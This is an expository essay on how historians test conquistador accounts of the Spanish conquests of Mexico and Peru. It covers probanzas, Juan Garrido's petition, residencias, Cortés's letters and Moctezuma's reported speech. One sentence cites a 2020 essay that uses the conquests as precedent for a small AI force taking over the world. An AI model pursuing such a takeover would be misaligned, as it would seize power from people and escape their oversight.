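# Conquistador accounts of the Spanish conquest and how historians have tested them

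## The two conquests and how to test a claim about them

The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru were two sixteenth-century wars that destroyed the Aztec and Inca empires and put most of their lands under the Spanish crown. The war in Mexico lasted a little over two years, from 1519 to 1521. The war in Peru began in 1532 and lasted forty years, if one counts to the fall of the last independent Inca court. The Spaniards numbered in the hundreds at first and later in the low thousands, and large indigenous forces fought beside them for most of both wars. Spaniards also wrote most of the early accounts, and many of them wanted something from the crown when they wrote.

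Hardly anyone disputes the outline of either war. The disputes begin with the numbers, the motives and the speeches.

### Mexico, 1519–1521

The Aztec empire was a league of three cities, Tenochtitlan, Texcoco and Tlacopan, in the lake basin where Mexico City now stands. Tenochtitlan, on an island in the lake, dominated the other two. Historians call the people of Tenochtitlan and its twin city, Tlatelolco, the Mexica. The Mexica were one of many Nahua peoples, speakers of Nahuatl who lived in city-states all over central Mexico. Each city-state, or *altepetl*, had its own ruler, land and history, and its people were loyal to it first. The empire left most local rulers in place and took tribute from them. Tlaxcala, a group of Nahua states to the east, had never submitted and was an old enemy of the Mexica.

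Hernán Cortés, a Spanish settler in Cuba, sailed in February 1519 although the island's governor, Diego Velázquez, had tried to cancel his commission. He reached the Gulf coast near modern Veracruz in April with roughly five hundred men. Maya lords further along the coast had given him twenty enslaved women, including Malintzin, who spoke both Nahuatl and Maya and became his interpreter. The Totonacs of Cempoala, subjects of the Aztec empire, joined him. The Tlaxcalans fought him for more than two weeks in September, then made peace and became his most important allies. In October Spaniards and Tlaxcalans killed many people at Cholula, and writers have argued over the reasons ever since. On 8 November 1519 Moctezuma, the ruler of Tenochtitlan, received Cortés in the city.

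The Spaniards stayed in Tenochtitlan for more than seven months. They took Moctezuma prisoner, though historians disagree about when. In the spring of 1520 Velázquez sent a larger force under Pánfilo de Narváez to subdue Cortés. Cortés marched to the coast, beat Narváez in a night attack and took most of his men into his own army. Meanwhile Pedro de Alvarado, whom Cortés had left in charge in Tenochtitlan, attacked the Mexica as they celebrated the festival of Toxcatl, and the city rose against the Spaniards. Moctezuma died in the last days of June. Spaniards said a stone thrown from the crowd killed him, but according to an indigenous account the Spaniards were responsible. On the night of 30 June the Spaniards and Tlaxcalans broke out of the city along a causeway and lost a great many men.

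The survivors reached Tlaxcala, which took them in. Smallpox, new to the mainland, spread through the basin that autumn and probably killed Moctezuma's successor, Cuitlahuac, after less than three months of rule. The army came back around the new year. Part of the ruling family of Texcoco changed sides, and one of its princes, Ixtlilxochitl, led warriors against his former allies. Tlaxcalan labourers under Spanish direction built thirteen small warships for the lake. The siege began in May 1521, and the last Mexica ruler, Cuauhtemoc, held out until 13 August, when the besiegers captured him.

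That was the end of one city and the empire it led, but much of what is now Mexico remained outside Spanish control. In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of eight recent books, Dyck (2024) reports the historian Stefan Rinke's view that "conquest of Tenochtitlan" would be the more truthful name, and that the city's conquest was the final stage of a larger war among Mesoamericans.

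### Peru, 1532–1572

The Inca empire ran along the Andes from the south of present-day Colombia into Chile, with its capital at Cuzco. The Incas proper were a minority who ruled many other peoples. Some of these peoples resented Cuzco, among them the Cañari in what is now Ecuador and the Huanca and Chachapoya in Peru. When the emperor Huayna Capac died in the later 1520s, probably of a disease brought by Europeans, two of his sons fought over the succession. Huascar held Cuzco, and Atahualpa had the main army in the north. Atahualpa's generals had only just won when the Spaniards climbed into the mountains.

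Francisco Pizarro, who had a royal licence to conquer Peru, reached the highland town of Cajamarca with 168 men on 15 November 1532. The next day his men ambushed Atahualpa in the main square, killed many of his attendants and took him alive. They collected an enormous ransom in gold and silver but executed him in 1533. Later that year they entered Cuzco with local allies and recognised Manco Inca, another of Huayna Capac's sons, as ruler, expecting him to do as they wished.

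Many short histories stop there, but in May 1536 Manco rebelled and laid siege to Cuzco. A Spanish garrison and its indigenous auxiliaries held the city for ten months, and one of Manco's generals attacked Lima. When the siege failed, Manco withdrew to Vilcabamba, in the forested mountains beyond Cuzco, where he and then three of his sons maintained an Inca state. The conquerors spent much of this time fighting each other. Hernando Pizarro, Francisco's brother, executed their former partner Diego de Almagro in 1538, and Almagro's supporters murdered Francisco in 1541. In 1572 the viceroy Francisco de Toledo sent an army into Vilcabamba, captured its last ruler, Túpac Amaru, and executed him in Cuzco.

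The evidence is worse for Peru than for Mexico. R. Alan Covey, whose history of the Inca collapse Dyck reviews, warns that few contemporaries recorded the last days of Inca rule, and that Spaniards who took no part in the conquest wrote most of the printed accounts.

### The handful-of-heroes story

In the usual story, a few hundred Spaniards under a daring captain land on an unknown shore and march on an empire of millions. They frighten or trick its superstitious ruler, seize him, and defeat armies many times their size with steel, horses, guns and nerve. Indigenous people appear mainly as the enemy. In a piece on the historian Matthew Restall, Kirkus Reviews describes the Mexican half of the story as an old "schoolbookish" narrative in which Cortés plays on native superstition and overcomes tens of thousands with a handful of men.

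People still ask about the conquest in a way that assumes the story, even where their answers have become more careful. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, a textbook account, asks how several hundred conquistadors could possibly have defeated powerful empires with large armies and millions of inhabitants. Dyck calls this a "misleading question" that scholars have been asking for most of the past five centuries. The textbook's list of answers starts with the boldness of men like Cortés and Pizarro, followed by firearms, horses and divisions within the empires, yet a few lines earlier it describes the Spaniards forming alliances with local peoples on the way to Cuzco.

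The story misleads because it assumes that the Spaniards fought alone. A reader who accepts it will look for some advantage large enough to overcome odds of a hundred to one, such as courage, steel, disease or cunning. But if tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans fought alongside the Spaniards, there may have been no such odds. Since the 1990s, scholars of the New Conquest History have made this objection and put the indigenous warriors, enslaved Africans, porters, cooks and interpreters back into the history of both wars. Writers on artificial intelligence have also begun to use the story. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) cites the conquests as evidence that a small AI force could take over the world.

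The story combines several claims, and some of them are true. Pizarro did have 168 men at Cajamarca. The claim that 168 men conquered Peru is much weaker, because the war continued for three decades after Pizarro's death and drew in thousands of other people. The claim that they won because they were braver or cleverer than the Incas is about causes, and a headcount can't establish it. The story is persuasive largely because people move from the first claim to the last without noticing.

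### Five questions to put to a claim

Rules for weighing testimony fill whole handbooks. For the conquest, five questions do most of the work:

1. Who first says it, and how long after the event?
2. What did that writer stand to gain?
3. Is a second source independent, or did its author copy the first?
4. Do enemies agree on it?
5. Is it physically possible, and do account books, archaeology or other records bear it out?

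These tests apply to one statement at a time, not to a whole book, because a writer who invents a speech on one page may give an accurate date on the next.

A case from Guatemala shows why the date of a source matters. Alvarado led an invasion there after the fall of Tenochtitlan, and according to tradition he killed Tecún Umán, a lord of the K'iche Maya, in battle in 1524. Tecún Umán is now a national hero, with statues and a place on the currency. But W. George Lovell, Christopher Lutz and Wendy Kramer, as Dyck reports, point out that no K'iche text from the time of the invasion mentions him, and that Spaniards began to record his name only in the late seventeenth century. Many scholars think he is a myth. A gap of a century and a half does not prove that, because a late writer may have had an early document, but someone has to show how the information reached that writer. Even an early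 date shows only that a writer was in a position to know what happened, not that he told the truth.

The question readers most often overuse is whether the writer stood to gain from a claim. Conquistadors wrote to win rewards, but a motive to lie does not make a statement false. Cortés stood to gain by telling the king that he had taken Tenochtitlan, and he had taken it. A motive does mean that the statement needs support from another source. An admission that harms the writer deserves more trust, though readers should check that it really harms him. A captain who reports terrible losses is also reporting how much he suffered in the king's service, which could help him win a reward. Even a witness with nothing to gain can be mistaken, for example about the size of a crowd.

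A second source supports a claim only if it is independent, meaning that its writer did not get his information from the first. Independent support is rarer than the number of books on the conquest suggests. Dyck complains that histories of the conquest are often simply reworkings of Cortés's letters, and Kirkus Reviews traces most of the story of Moctezuma's meek surrender to a letter by Cortés. Ten historians who rely on the same letter count as one witness. The usual signs of copying are a shared mistake or the same odd detail at the same point in the narrative. Proof of copying doesn't refute the claim, but it means the second book adds no support for it.

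Agreement between enemies is about the best support that testimony can give. Spaniards remember the flight from Tenochtitlan in June 1520 as the Noche Triste, the Sad Night, while Rinke calls it the Battle of the Toltec Canal, but both sides describe a Spanish rout. They disagree on the number of dead, so historians can be confident of the rout but not of the death toll. "Enemies" should include other Spaniards. Velázquez's friends hated Cortés, and Almagro's men hated the Pizarros, so what they conceded about each other is useful evidence. The Tlaxcalans fought the Spaniards for some weeks and then fought beside them, which makes them poor outside witnesses to anything the two did together. Enemies can also share an interest, such as blaming a dead ruler, and their agreement is then weaker evidence. When they contradict each other, as they do over who killed Moctezuma, the contradiction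 shows only that at least one account is wrong. Rinke concedes that certain events can't be explained even with several versions available.

A claim that fails on physical grounds has to be rejected or at least revised, whoever supports it. For example, Alvarado is known as "the conqueror of Guatemala", but Lovell, Lutz and Kramer traced his movements and found that he spent a total of six and a half years there between 1523 and 1541. His brother Jorge brought more of the country under Spanish control. Passing this test is very weak evidence that a claim is true, because many things that could have happened did not. Positive support has to come from records that weren't written to impress a king. To study Alvarado's failed expedition to the northern Inca lands in 1534, Lovell used bills of sale, town-council minutes and a roll call. Archaeology can also test descriptions of physical things,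 though not reports of speech, such as what Moctezuma said to Cortés. David Carballo used the remains of buildings at Ixtacamaxtitlán, on Cortés's route inland, to contradict what the conquistador Bernal Díaz del Castillo wrote about skull racks and military equipment.

Many arguments about the conquest rely on what writers left out. An omission is evidence only if the writer knew of the thing and had reason to mention it. A Spaniard asking for a reward had no reason to dwell on the thousands of Tlaxcalans who had shared the work, and Dyck remarks on the Spaniards' habit of ignoring or undercounting indigenous people. We can therefore learn very little about whether the Tlaxcalans were there from their absence in his petition. K'iche writers had good reason to name a great lord who died in battle, so the lack of early K'iche references to Tecún Umán is some evidence against the story about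 him. Even then, the surviving papers are only part of what was written. Historians long believed that two volumes of the council records of Santiago de Guatemala were lost, but they are at the Hispanic Society of America in New York. They contain evidence that a Kaqchikel Maya king, Cahí Ymox, led a second rising against the Spaniards between 1533 and 1535.

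## What a conquistador gained by testifying

The men who joined a Spanish expedition were investors as much as soldiers. The crown licensed the expedition but usually put in little or no money. The captain raised the rest from his own estate, from partners and from merchants who sold him ships and food on credit. His men brought their own weapons and, if they could afford one, a horse, and drew no wages. When they took treasure, royal officials set aside a fifth for the king, the captain took his portion, and the men divided what remained into shares. A horseman generally got about twice as much as a man on foot.

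The ransom at Cajamarca made ordinary men rich, but plunder elsewhere was often disappointing, and a man could easily end a campaign in debt. Conquistadors hoped for a lasting reward, such as a town office, a pension or, best of all, an *encomienda*, a royal grant of the tribute and labour of an indigenous community. The holder did not own the land, and in return he was supposed to keep arms ready for the king's service and see that the community received Christian teaching. Captains handed out encomiendas on the spot, but only the crown could make them secure. Cortés began distributing them in Mexico without permission, and in 1523 Charles V ordered him to stop. In 1542 the king tried to prevent holders from leaving them to their heirs, then partly gave way after settlers protested and, in Peru, rebelled. So even men who already held encomiendas, and their children after them, had to keep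 proving that they deserved them.

### How a probanza worked

The usual proof was a *probanza de méritos*, a file of questions and witnesses' sworn answers. The petitioner went before a local judge and a notary, asked for a hearing, and handed in a list of questions that he or his lawyer had drafted. The first question was normally whether the witness knew him. The others were statements of what he had done, each preceded by "do they know that".

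In one such list of questions from Guatemala, Juan de la Tovilla asked whether witnesses knew that his late father had come to Mexico with Cortés and served "always at his own cost, with his person, arms, horses and servants". The list mistakenly names the commander as Don Martín Cortés, Marqués del Valle, who was Hernán's son and was born about eleven years after the fall of Tenochtitlan. A witness who answered that the whole question was true would have sworn to this mistake too.

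The petitioner also chose the witnesses. Many were old comrades who might later need him as a witness for their own petitions. Each took an oath, gave his age and answered the "general questions" about whether he was a relative or an enemy of the petitioner or had a stake in the result. In a 1573 file from Mexico City, published in translation by King's College London, a friar named Antonio Roldán swears that the people he is testifying for suffered great hardship. He gives his age as over fifty, declares that the general questions do not apply to him, and confirms and signs his statement before a royal notary.

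Most answers repeat the wording of the question. A witness would add that he had seen the thing himself, had heard it from others, or knew it as common knowledge. Only the first is eyewitness testimony, so a reader has to check each answer for that claim. The notary turned speech into legal prose, but some of the witness's own voice could survive. After the English took the town of Santo Thomé in 1618, Spanish officials put the same questions to the treasurer, García de Aguilar, and to Juliana de Moxica, a cook who had been in the English camp. The Early Americas Digital Archive's *The Audiencia of Sta Fee to the King* points out that the two described the same people and events in different words and in different ways. A deposition is most useful where a witness adds to what the question says or won't confirm part of it.

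The notary then produced a signed and sealed copy, and the judge added a decree that made it valid as evidence. The petitioner sent it or took it himself to the Council of the Indies in Spain, the king's board for American affairs. Officials did not always grant what petitioners asked for. Gregorio de Villalobos, credited with bringing the first cattle to Mexico in 1521, made a probanza, but after a long case the high court in Mexico City still did not grant his descendants everything they had requested.

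### What the procedure rewarded

*Writing as Poaching* (Folger 2011), a study of these files, argues that the Spanish bureaucracy both forced and invited people to present themselves as perfect subjects of the king. MacLeod (1998) called his article on them *Self-Promotion*. Much of the distortion did not require lying. The king owed little to a man who had already been paid, so petitioners stressed that they had served at their own expense and gone hungry. Hundreds of others had been at the same siege, so each man needed a deed that set him apart. Because the crown rewarded men for conquering a province, few petitioners mentioned that fighting continued there, and they described its "conquest and pacification" as complete.

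Conquistadors began making probanzas early. On 20 August 1520, seven weeks after the flight from Tenochtitlan, an agent of Cortés made one at Tepeaca about his efforts to recover the treasure. The University of New Mexico Libraries hold a copy.

The same incentives led petitioners to leave out other fighters. Restall (2000), in *Black Conquistadors*, read the published summaries of 1,385 probanzas by conquistadors of Mexico and their relatives and found only a few passing comments on the part Africans played. In one, a woman listed "two horses and a servant lad and two blacks" as costs. A petitioner who claimed to have served at his own expense had a reason to mention enslaved men as property, but none to mention what they did in battle.

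Several chroniclers blamed an African who came with Narváez for bringing smallpox to Mexico. Restall regards this as classic scapegoating, since other sources, including a 1520 report by a judge in Santo Domingo, attribute the disease to indigenous Cubans on the same ships. Nava (2019) cites the Tlaxcalan historian Diego Muñoz Camargo, who wrote that his people at first could not tell whether the Africans painted themselves black or were gods of water.

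### Juan Garrido's petition, claim by claim

Juan Garrido was probably born in West Africa around 1480 and reached Lisbon when he was young. He may have arrived as a slave, but he described himself in Spanish documents as black and free. On 27 September 1538 he opened a probanza in Mexico City. The historian Ricardo Alegría printed the whole file in 1990. According to History Workshop, nobody can know whether Garrido wrote or dictated it. The opening petition, which Restall translates, lists the claims his witnesses were to support. Most of these claims can be checked against other records.

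Juan Garrido begins his testimony by calling himself a *vecino*, or citizen, of Mexico City. Landers and Schwaller confirm this in *Juan Garrido*, where they write that he received citizenship and a house plot in the Spanish centre on 10 February 1525.

Garrido next says that he served from the time Cortés entered the country, and that "in his company I was present at all the invasions and conquests and pacifications". The first claim is uncertain. Landers and Schwaller say he sailed from Cuba with Cortés, but Sánchez Sánchez (2020), in *Juan Garrido, el negro conquistador*, thinks he more likely came with Narváez in 1520. Restall objects that this idea depends on assuming that any unnamed black man in the sources must be Garrido. The objection also weakens the common view that Garrido is the African whom indigenous painters showed beside Cortés.

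The second half of Garrido's claim can't be literally true. In 1523 he went to Michoacán and Zacatula under Antonio de Carvajal, not Cortés, and when Cortés left for Honduras in October 1524, Garrido was in Mexico City guarding the aqueduct. But saying "all" when he meant "most" doesn't mean he invented his career.

Garrido also says he did everything at his own expense, without salary, without an allotment of natives (an encomienda) "or anything else". The town council's minutes are the best test of this claim, because the clerk was not trying to impress the king on Garrido's behalf. Sánchez Sánchez found in them that the council employed Garrido as its doorman, who called the councillors to meetings and set out the table and benches. In August 1524 it also put him in charge of the water from Chapultepec, at fifty gold pesos a year. He held that post only until 29 December, so he can't have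 earned much more than seventeen pesos from it.

Juan Garrido's claim that he received no encomienda "or anything else" can be defended as literally true, since the council paid him for looking after water and benches, not for fighting. But Landers (2013), in *Garrido, Juan*, treats the plot and the posts as rewards for his services in the conquest, which would make "or anything else" false. His claim about the encomienda is easier to believe because Africans very seldom received one, though Restall has seen some indication that a few did in early Hispaniola.

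Garrido says that he is married and has always lived in the city. He was married, but he had not always lived there. A few lines later he lists his campaigns in Puerto Rico and Cuba, and he had come back from the Pacific coast only two years before. The claim was probably meant to show him as a settled householder, the kind of colonist the crown wanted.

Garrido recalls "much hunger and privation" on the failed voyage he made with Cortés to the southern sea, which reached Baja California in the mid-1530s. He leaves out his own position on it. According to Encyclopedia.com's entry *Garrido, Juan*, he led a gang of black and indigenous slaves who were to work as miners, and he owned a share in them. He is just as brief about Puerto Rico, where, Landers writes, he had African slaves mining gold for him and joined slave raids on neighbouring islands. Although he was African himself, Garrido was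 writing for the same readers as the Spanish veterans and had as little reason as they did to mention other Africans.

Garrido's last claim is that he was the first to sow wheat in New Spain, as the Spaniards called Mexico. Francisco López de Gómara, who wrote a life of Cortés without having seen Mexico, tells a similar story. A black man of Cortés's, named "as I think" Juan Garrido, planted three grains that he had found in a sack of rice, and one of the plants bore 180 more. Gómara calls him a slave, which Garrido would never have done, so Gómara probably did not copy the petition. But both men were close to Cortés, and the story may have come from his household. It is decent evidence that Garrido grew wheat, though neither man could be sure that nobody had tried it before.

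Landers reports that Garrido also stated that he had buried the Spanish dead and, in 1521, built a chapel where they lay. This is the best supported of his special claims. On 8 March 1524, the town council used Garrido's chapel as a landmark when recording the position of another man's garden. Nobody involved had anything to gain from mentioning it. The record shows that the chapel stood by then, but not that he built it in 1521.

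Printed versions can differ, so it helps to compare them. In Restall's English text, Garrido claims to have introduced maize, which Mexicans had been growing for thousands of years, but the Spanish text in Sánchez Sánchez and the quotation in Acción Cultural Española's *La Florida* both have wheat. In Restall, Garrido has served for thirty years, which takes his service back to the invasion of Puerto Rico in 1508; in Sánchez Sánchez, he has served for thirty-five. Restall's text also has him request a probanza "to the perpetuity of the king". This is probably a garbled form of the legal phrase *ad perpetuam rei memoriam*, "for the lasting memory of the matter", since some notaries spelled *rei* as *rey*, the Spanish for king.

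Landers and Schwaller attribute his 1538 petition to lack of money. Sánchez Sánchez points to September 1537, when the viceroy, Antonio de Mendoza, suppressed what he took to be a conspiracy of black slaves, had suspects executed and forbade black people to carry weapons without their masters' permission. A free black veteran had good reason just then to put his loyalty on record. The dates fit this explanation, but he does not mention the scare in his opening statement, and he was short of money in any case.

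### The residencia, where enemies testified

A *residencia* was the judicial review of an official leaving his post. A judge, often his successor, had it publicly announced, and the official had to stay and answer. The judge questioned witnesses in secret from his own list of questions and drew up charges, while anyone with a grievance could bring a separate claim. The official replied with his own witnesses and could appeal to Spain. The CUNY Dominican Studies Institute's *Transcription No. 054* (2025) is devoted to one of these question lists, for the officials of Santo Domingo. The list dates from 15 September 1519, the month Cortés was fighting the Tlaxcalans, so the conquistadors knew from the start that they might face such a review.

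In a residencia, men who had received a poor encomienda, or none, talked about hidden gold, bribes and killings that they would never have mentioned in a comrade's probanza. In 1529 Pedro de Alvarado had to answer for the attack at Toxcatl, and Cortés's enemies testified against him at length. But a residencia had its own bias, because secrecy protected liars as well as honest witnesses, and the judge might be a rival who hoped to find wrongdoing.

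The defence half of the file is in effect another probanza. When a royal inspector charged Viceroy Mendoza with misconduct in the 1540s, in a similar procedure called a *visita*, Mendoza had witnesses examined using his own list of questions, which covered the charges one by one. One question was whether they knew that he had given a certain man a staff of office only to keep an eye on the people who had sailed with him. An inquiry into one official can therefore contain two sets of leading questions about the same act, written to support opposite conclusions. In this case both sides assume that Mendoza handed over the staff and dispute only his purpose. Historians can also compare a man's statements when he testified in a friend's probanza and again in a residencia.

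The closest thing to a residencia for Garrido is a lawsuit that Sánchez Sánchez found. In August 1541 the prosecutor of the Council of the Indies complained that a black man named Juan Garrido, who had come from New Spain, had brought a free indigenous man to Ciudad Real and sold him as a slave. Charles V ordered the local magistrate to make the buyer prove title, and to free the man if the buyer could not. The prosecutor sued the buyer in 1544. Pedro, the man Garrido had sold, testified that he knew Cortés's sons, which makes it very likely that this was the same Garrido. Garrido had apparently gone to Spain to press his petition for a reward. That petition does not mention that he sold people, and the prosecutor's complaint leaves out the chapel he had built for the dead.

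### How far to trust a probanza

Probanzas are good evidence that a man took part in a campaign, and of roughly when he served, under whom, and what he brought with him. Witnesses testified under oath, with names and dates, in towns full of people who had been on the same campaigns. If a man falsely claimed to have fought at Tenochtitlan, veterans who wanted the same encomiendas had good reason to expose him.

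Nobody cross-examined the witnesses at an ordinary hearing, and a rival could contradict only the claims he heard about. Neighbours also had their own exaggerations to protect. They all gained by agreeing that the conquest was complete and that Spaniards had done it, so their agreement on those points is very weak evidence. Comrades who endorsed a man's account of his bravery also can't establish that he changed the course of the battle.

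A royal grant that recites a conquistador's services may not independently confirm them, because officials may have copied the account from his petition. Jorge Cañizares-Esguerra and Adrian Masters make a related point in *The Radical Spanish Empire* (2026), which draws on tens of thousands of documents from 26 archives, according to Not Even Past's *The Radical Spanish Empire Roundtable*. In one of their examples, reported by Americas Quarterly, petitioners used racial labels to attack their rivals, and officials then wrote the same labels into decrees.

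## Cortés's letters to Charles V as a legal defence

Cortés left Cuba with written orders from Governor Velázquez, dated 23 October 1518, to look for an earlier fleet under Juan de Grijalva and for Christian captives in Yucatán, to explore, and to trade. The orders did not give him permission to settle. Elliott (1986) explains in *Cortés, Velázquez and Charles V* that Velázquez could not give that permission because he was still waiting for it from Spain. The crown granted it to Velázquez on 13 November 1518, and a ship brought the news to the Mexican coast on 1 July 1519. By then Cortés was setting up a colony in territory his superior had the right to settle, and Velázquez could have him arrested as a traitor.

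Only the king could overrule Velázquez, so Cortés needed to give the king a good reason for his disobedience before Velázquez's friends gave their account. He wrote a *relación*, a formal report to a superior. Anievas Gamallo (2003), in *Muy alto y poderoso y muy católico príncipe*, points out that readers presumed such a report to be true, and that Cortés's orders were to report to Velázquez, so he had no authority to write to the king.

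| Letter | Date | Writer | Main business |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 July 1519 | Council of Veracruz | The new town and the break with Velázquez |
| Second | 30 October 1520 | Cortés | The march inland, Moctezuma's submission, the loss of Tenochtitlan |
| Third | 15 May 1522 | Cortés | The siege, and a royal inspector sent to replace him |
| Fourth | 15 October 1524 | Cortés | The government of New Spain and his rivals' plots |
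| Fifth | September 1526 | Cortés | The disastrous expedition to Honduras |

Modern editions, such as Cortés's *Letters from Mexico*, print the council's letter as the first of the five because nobody has found the one that Cortés claimed to have sent with it. Valero Silva (1965), in *Veracruz y la legitimidad*, doubts that he sent one. A letter of his own would have had to explain the revolt against Velázquez and the fifth of the plunder that he took for himself after the king's fifth. Elliott also thinks it conceivable that Cortés never wrote one. The suspicion is reasonable, but the letter's absence does not confirm it, because the letter could have been lost.

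### The founding of Veracruz

The councillors told the king how their town began, and Francis MacNutt translated their account in *Letters of Cortes* (1908). It has four steps:

1. Some gentlemen of the company told Cortés that the land seemed rich and that trading for gold, as Velázquez had ordered, would profit only Velázquez and Cortés. They formally required him to stop trading and appoint magistrates for a town, and warned that they would lodge a protest if he refused.
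2. Cortés took a night to think about it. Then he agreed, founded the Villa Rica de la Vera Cruz and appointed its council.
3. The next day the council asked to see his orders from Velázquez, read them, and found that his powers had expired.
4. As the town now had neither judge nor commander, the council elected Cortés to both posts in the king's name, until the king should decide otherwise.

Cortés had appointed the town officials who then gave him his command. MacNutt calls the formalities "a trifle farcical", and Bernal Díaz, who was there, quoted a proverb that means roughly "you beg me for it, and I want it". The arrangement still made legal sense, because Cortés no longer held his command from Velázquez. Valero Silva argues that this left the king almost no way to punish Cortés, since Charles could take the command away only by first accepting that a lawful town had conferred it. That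 argument goes too far, because Charles was free to declare Cortés a rebel, as Juan Rodríguez de Fonseca, the bishop who managed American affairs at court, urged him to do.

The demand was probably less spontaneous than the councillors claimed. According to Díaz, Cortés first pretended to agree with Velázquez's supporters that the expedition should go home, and the disappointed soldiers then insisted on staying. When some of Velázquez's men complained that they had not taken part in the election, Cortés locked up the most active of them on his ship.

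The settlers also signed a petition. According to the councillors' summary, they asked the king to give Velázquez no office in the new land, to order a residencia of him, and to confirm Cortés as their captain and judge until the country was "conquered and pacified". A petition from the company dated 20 June 1519 survives in Spain, and John Schwaller and Helen Nader have published it with short lives of its 318 signers. The plan therefore had wide support on paper three weeks before the council wrote. It is unclear how many signed freely, since each man was safer from a charge of treason if all the others signed as well. Valero Silva dates the founding to 22 April, at the landing, and Elliott dates it to June and July. The petition shows that it was clearly under way by 20 June.

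Elliott calls the council's letter "a brilliant piece of special pleading", largely dictated by Cortés. The councillors said little about the earlier voyages to the coast and nothing about the formal possession Grijalva had taken on Velázquez's behalf. They also begged the king to grant Velázquez no authority there, and to revoke any he might already have granted. A ship had brought news of Velázquez's appointment nine days before they dated the letter, so they knew of it but wrote as if they didn't. This is the strongest evidence for Elliott's reading, since it does not depend on guesses about Cortés's character.

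### The Siete Partidas

The historian Viktor Frankl traced the reasoning behind this to the *Siete Partidas*, a law code drawn up under Alfonso X of Castile between 1256 and 1263 and first printed in Seville in 1491. In the code, the king and his subjects form one community with a common duty to protect the public good against private interests. Only a demand from all the good men of the land could set a law aside, and at Veracruz those men were Cortés's soldiers. Cortés's wish to found a colony could represent the public good against the private greed of Velázquez, who wanted trade. That explains why the councillors wrote at such length about Velázquez's greed and praised Cortés for giving up his own trading profits.

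Elliott, in *The Mental World of Hernan Cortes*, accepts Frankl's argument but warns against making Cortés too learned. Cortés had spent two years at Salamanca and many more as a notary, and he picked up phrases quickly. Some of his sayings that scholars have traced to Aristotle or Livy also appear, almost word for word, in *La Celestina*, a popular novel of 1499. He could have absorbed the doctrine from legal practice without consulting the code. For someone judging the letters, it matters more that the events at Veracruz fit the legal argument more neatly than real mutinies and petitions usually would.

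Cortés used the same device again in December 1521, when Cristóbal de Tapia landed with a royal commission to take over the government. Cortés avoided him. Delegates from the Spanish towns, including one Cortés had hurriedly founded for the purpose, met Tapia and told him, in the customary Castilian form, that they obeyed the royal order but would not carry it out. Tapia went back to Hispaniola.

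### The king's decision

The council's two envoys, Alonso Hernández de Puertocarrero and Francisco de Montejo, sailed with the letter and a cargo of treasure in July 1519. Cortés dates their departure to the 16th, Elliott to the 26th. Officials in Seville impounded the treasure, and the envoys did not reach Charles until March 1520. The gold and featherwork reached him in April and made the envoys' case more attractive. Charles put off a decision, but he would not condemn Cortés.

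Charles decided between Cortés and Velázquez only after returning to Spain in 1522. A special tribunal found for Cortés, and by a decree of 15 October Charles named him governor and captain general of New Spain. Velázquez could still sue Cortés for debts, but the judges ruled that even if Velázquez had put more money into the expedition, he could not claim credit for the conquest.

The decree settled the case in Cortés's favour, but it is not evidence that his letters were true. The judges had to decide which of two Spaniards had the better claim to New Spain, and neither claimant had any interest in denying that it now belonged to Charles. Tenochtitlan had fallen fourteen months earlier, and its wealth was arriving in Spain. Charles did not entirely trust Cortés, and he appointed four royal officials to help him govern.

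### Moctezuma's speech of submission

Cortés wrote the Second Letter in the autumn of 1520, while preparing to retake Tenochtitlan, from which the Mexica had driven him that summer. He could not report that he held the Aztec empire, so he argued that it already belonged to Charles, claiming that Moctezuma had given it up voluntarily.

The letter contains two speeches to this effect. In the first, on the day the Spaniards entered Tenochtitlan, Moctezuma explains that his people are not natives of the land. A lord had brought their ancestors there as his vassals and later gone home. They had always expected his descendants to come and rule them. Since the Spaniards come from where the sun rises and speak of a great king who sent them, Moctezuma believes this king is his people's "natural lord" and promises to obey him. In the second speech, given later, he makes the submission formal with his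 nobles present.

If the speeches in which Moctezuma accepted Charles as his lord are genuine, he and his people were Charles's vassals. Their rising in 1520 was then a rebellion, and Cortés besieged their city to put down a revolt on behalf of its rightful king. Without the submission, he was an invader with no permission to be there. Spanish jurists had worried about this problem for years, and since 1513 captains had been supposed to read out a demand for submission, the *requerimiento*, before they attacked. Cortés ordered a notary to record that he had done so at Tabasco and again in Tlaxcala, and both times he was met with arrows. Moctezuma, by Cortés's account, agreed to submit.

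Frankl, as Anievas Gamallo explains, saw a further advantage in the speech. Spain held the Caribbean islands by papal grant, and Velázquez and the heirs of Columbus had rights there. The speech gave Charles a separate title to Mexico, by inheritance from the ancient lord and by the consent of its princes, much as he held the German empire. In the same letter, Cortés told Charles that he had as much right to call himself emperor of the new land as of Germany.

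The wording of the speech is certainly not Moctezuma's. Elliott, drawing on Eulalia Guzmán's annotated edition, finds echoes of the New Testament in it. Moctezuma gives thanks that what his people long expected has come in his time, much as Simeon does in the temple. He lifts his clothes to show that he is flesh and bone, as the risen Christ showed the disciples. "Natural lord" and "vassal" are terms from Castilian law. These borrowings alone do not prove that Cortés made up the whole scene. Malintzin translated whatever Moctezuma said from Nahuatl into Maya, Gerónimo de Aguilar translated the Maya into Spanish, and Cortés wrote it down almost a year later, so even an honest report would have sounded Spanish. For the same reason, its exact words cannot establish that Moctezuma transferred sovereignty.

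The account of Moctezuma's submission rests on Cortés's word. Cortés told the king that he had lost all his papers, including his agreements with the natives, in the recent "misfortune", meaning the flight from Tenochtitlan. Valero Silva suspects that the record of Moctezuma's vassalage was among them, and wonders whether Cortés sometimes found it convenient to lose documents with legal flaws. Valero Silva has no proof of this, and an army that lost most of its gold on the causeway could easily have lost its archive too.

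A Nahua version of Moctezuma's speech is not independent evidence of his submission, though many readers have treated it as support. In the Florentine Codex, which Nahua scholars compiled with the Franciscan friar Bernardino de Sahagún, Moctezuma also greets Cortés as someone whose coming his forebears had foretold, and says he has only been looking after the throne for him. But the Nahua scholars worked on their account of the conquest from the 1550s. A Seville printer had published the Second Letter in 1522, Gómara's life of Cortés came out in 1552, and Franciscans who saw Cortés as God's instrument had been teaching young Nahuas for a generation. Elliott knows of no pre-conquest evidence for a tradition of a lord returning from the east. Gesa Mackenthun, whom Anievas Gamallo quotes, thinks the myth took shape around 1550, when the conquerors needed to justify the conquest and the conquered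 needed to explain it. The idea that the Mexica took Cortés for the god Quetzalcoatl, whom he never mentions, arose in the same years.

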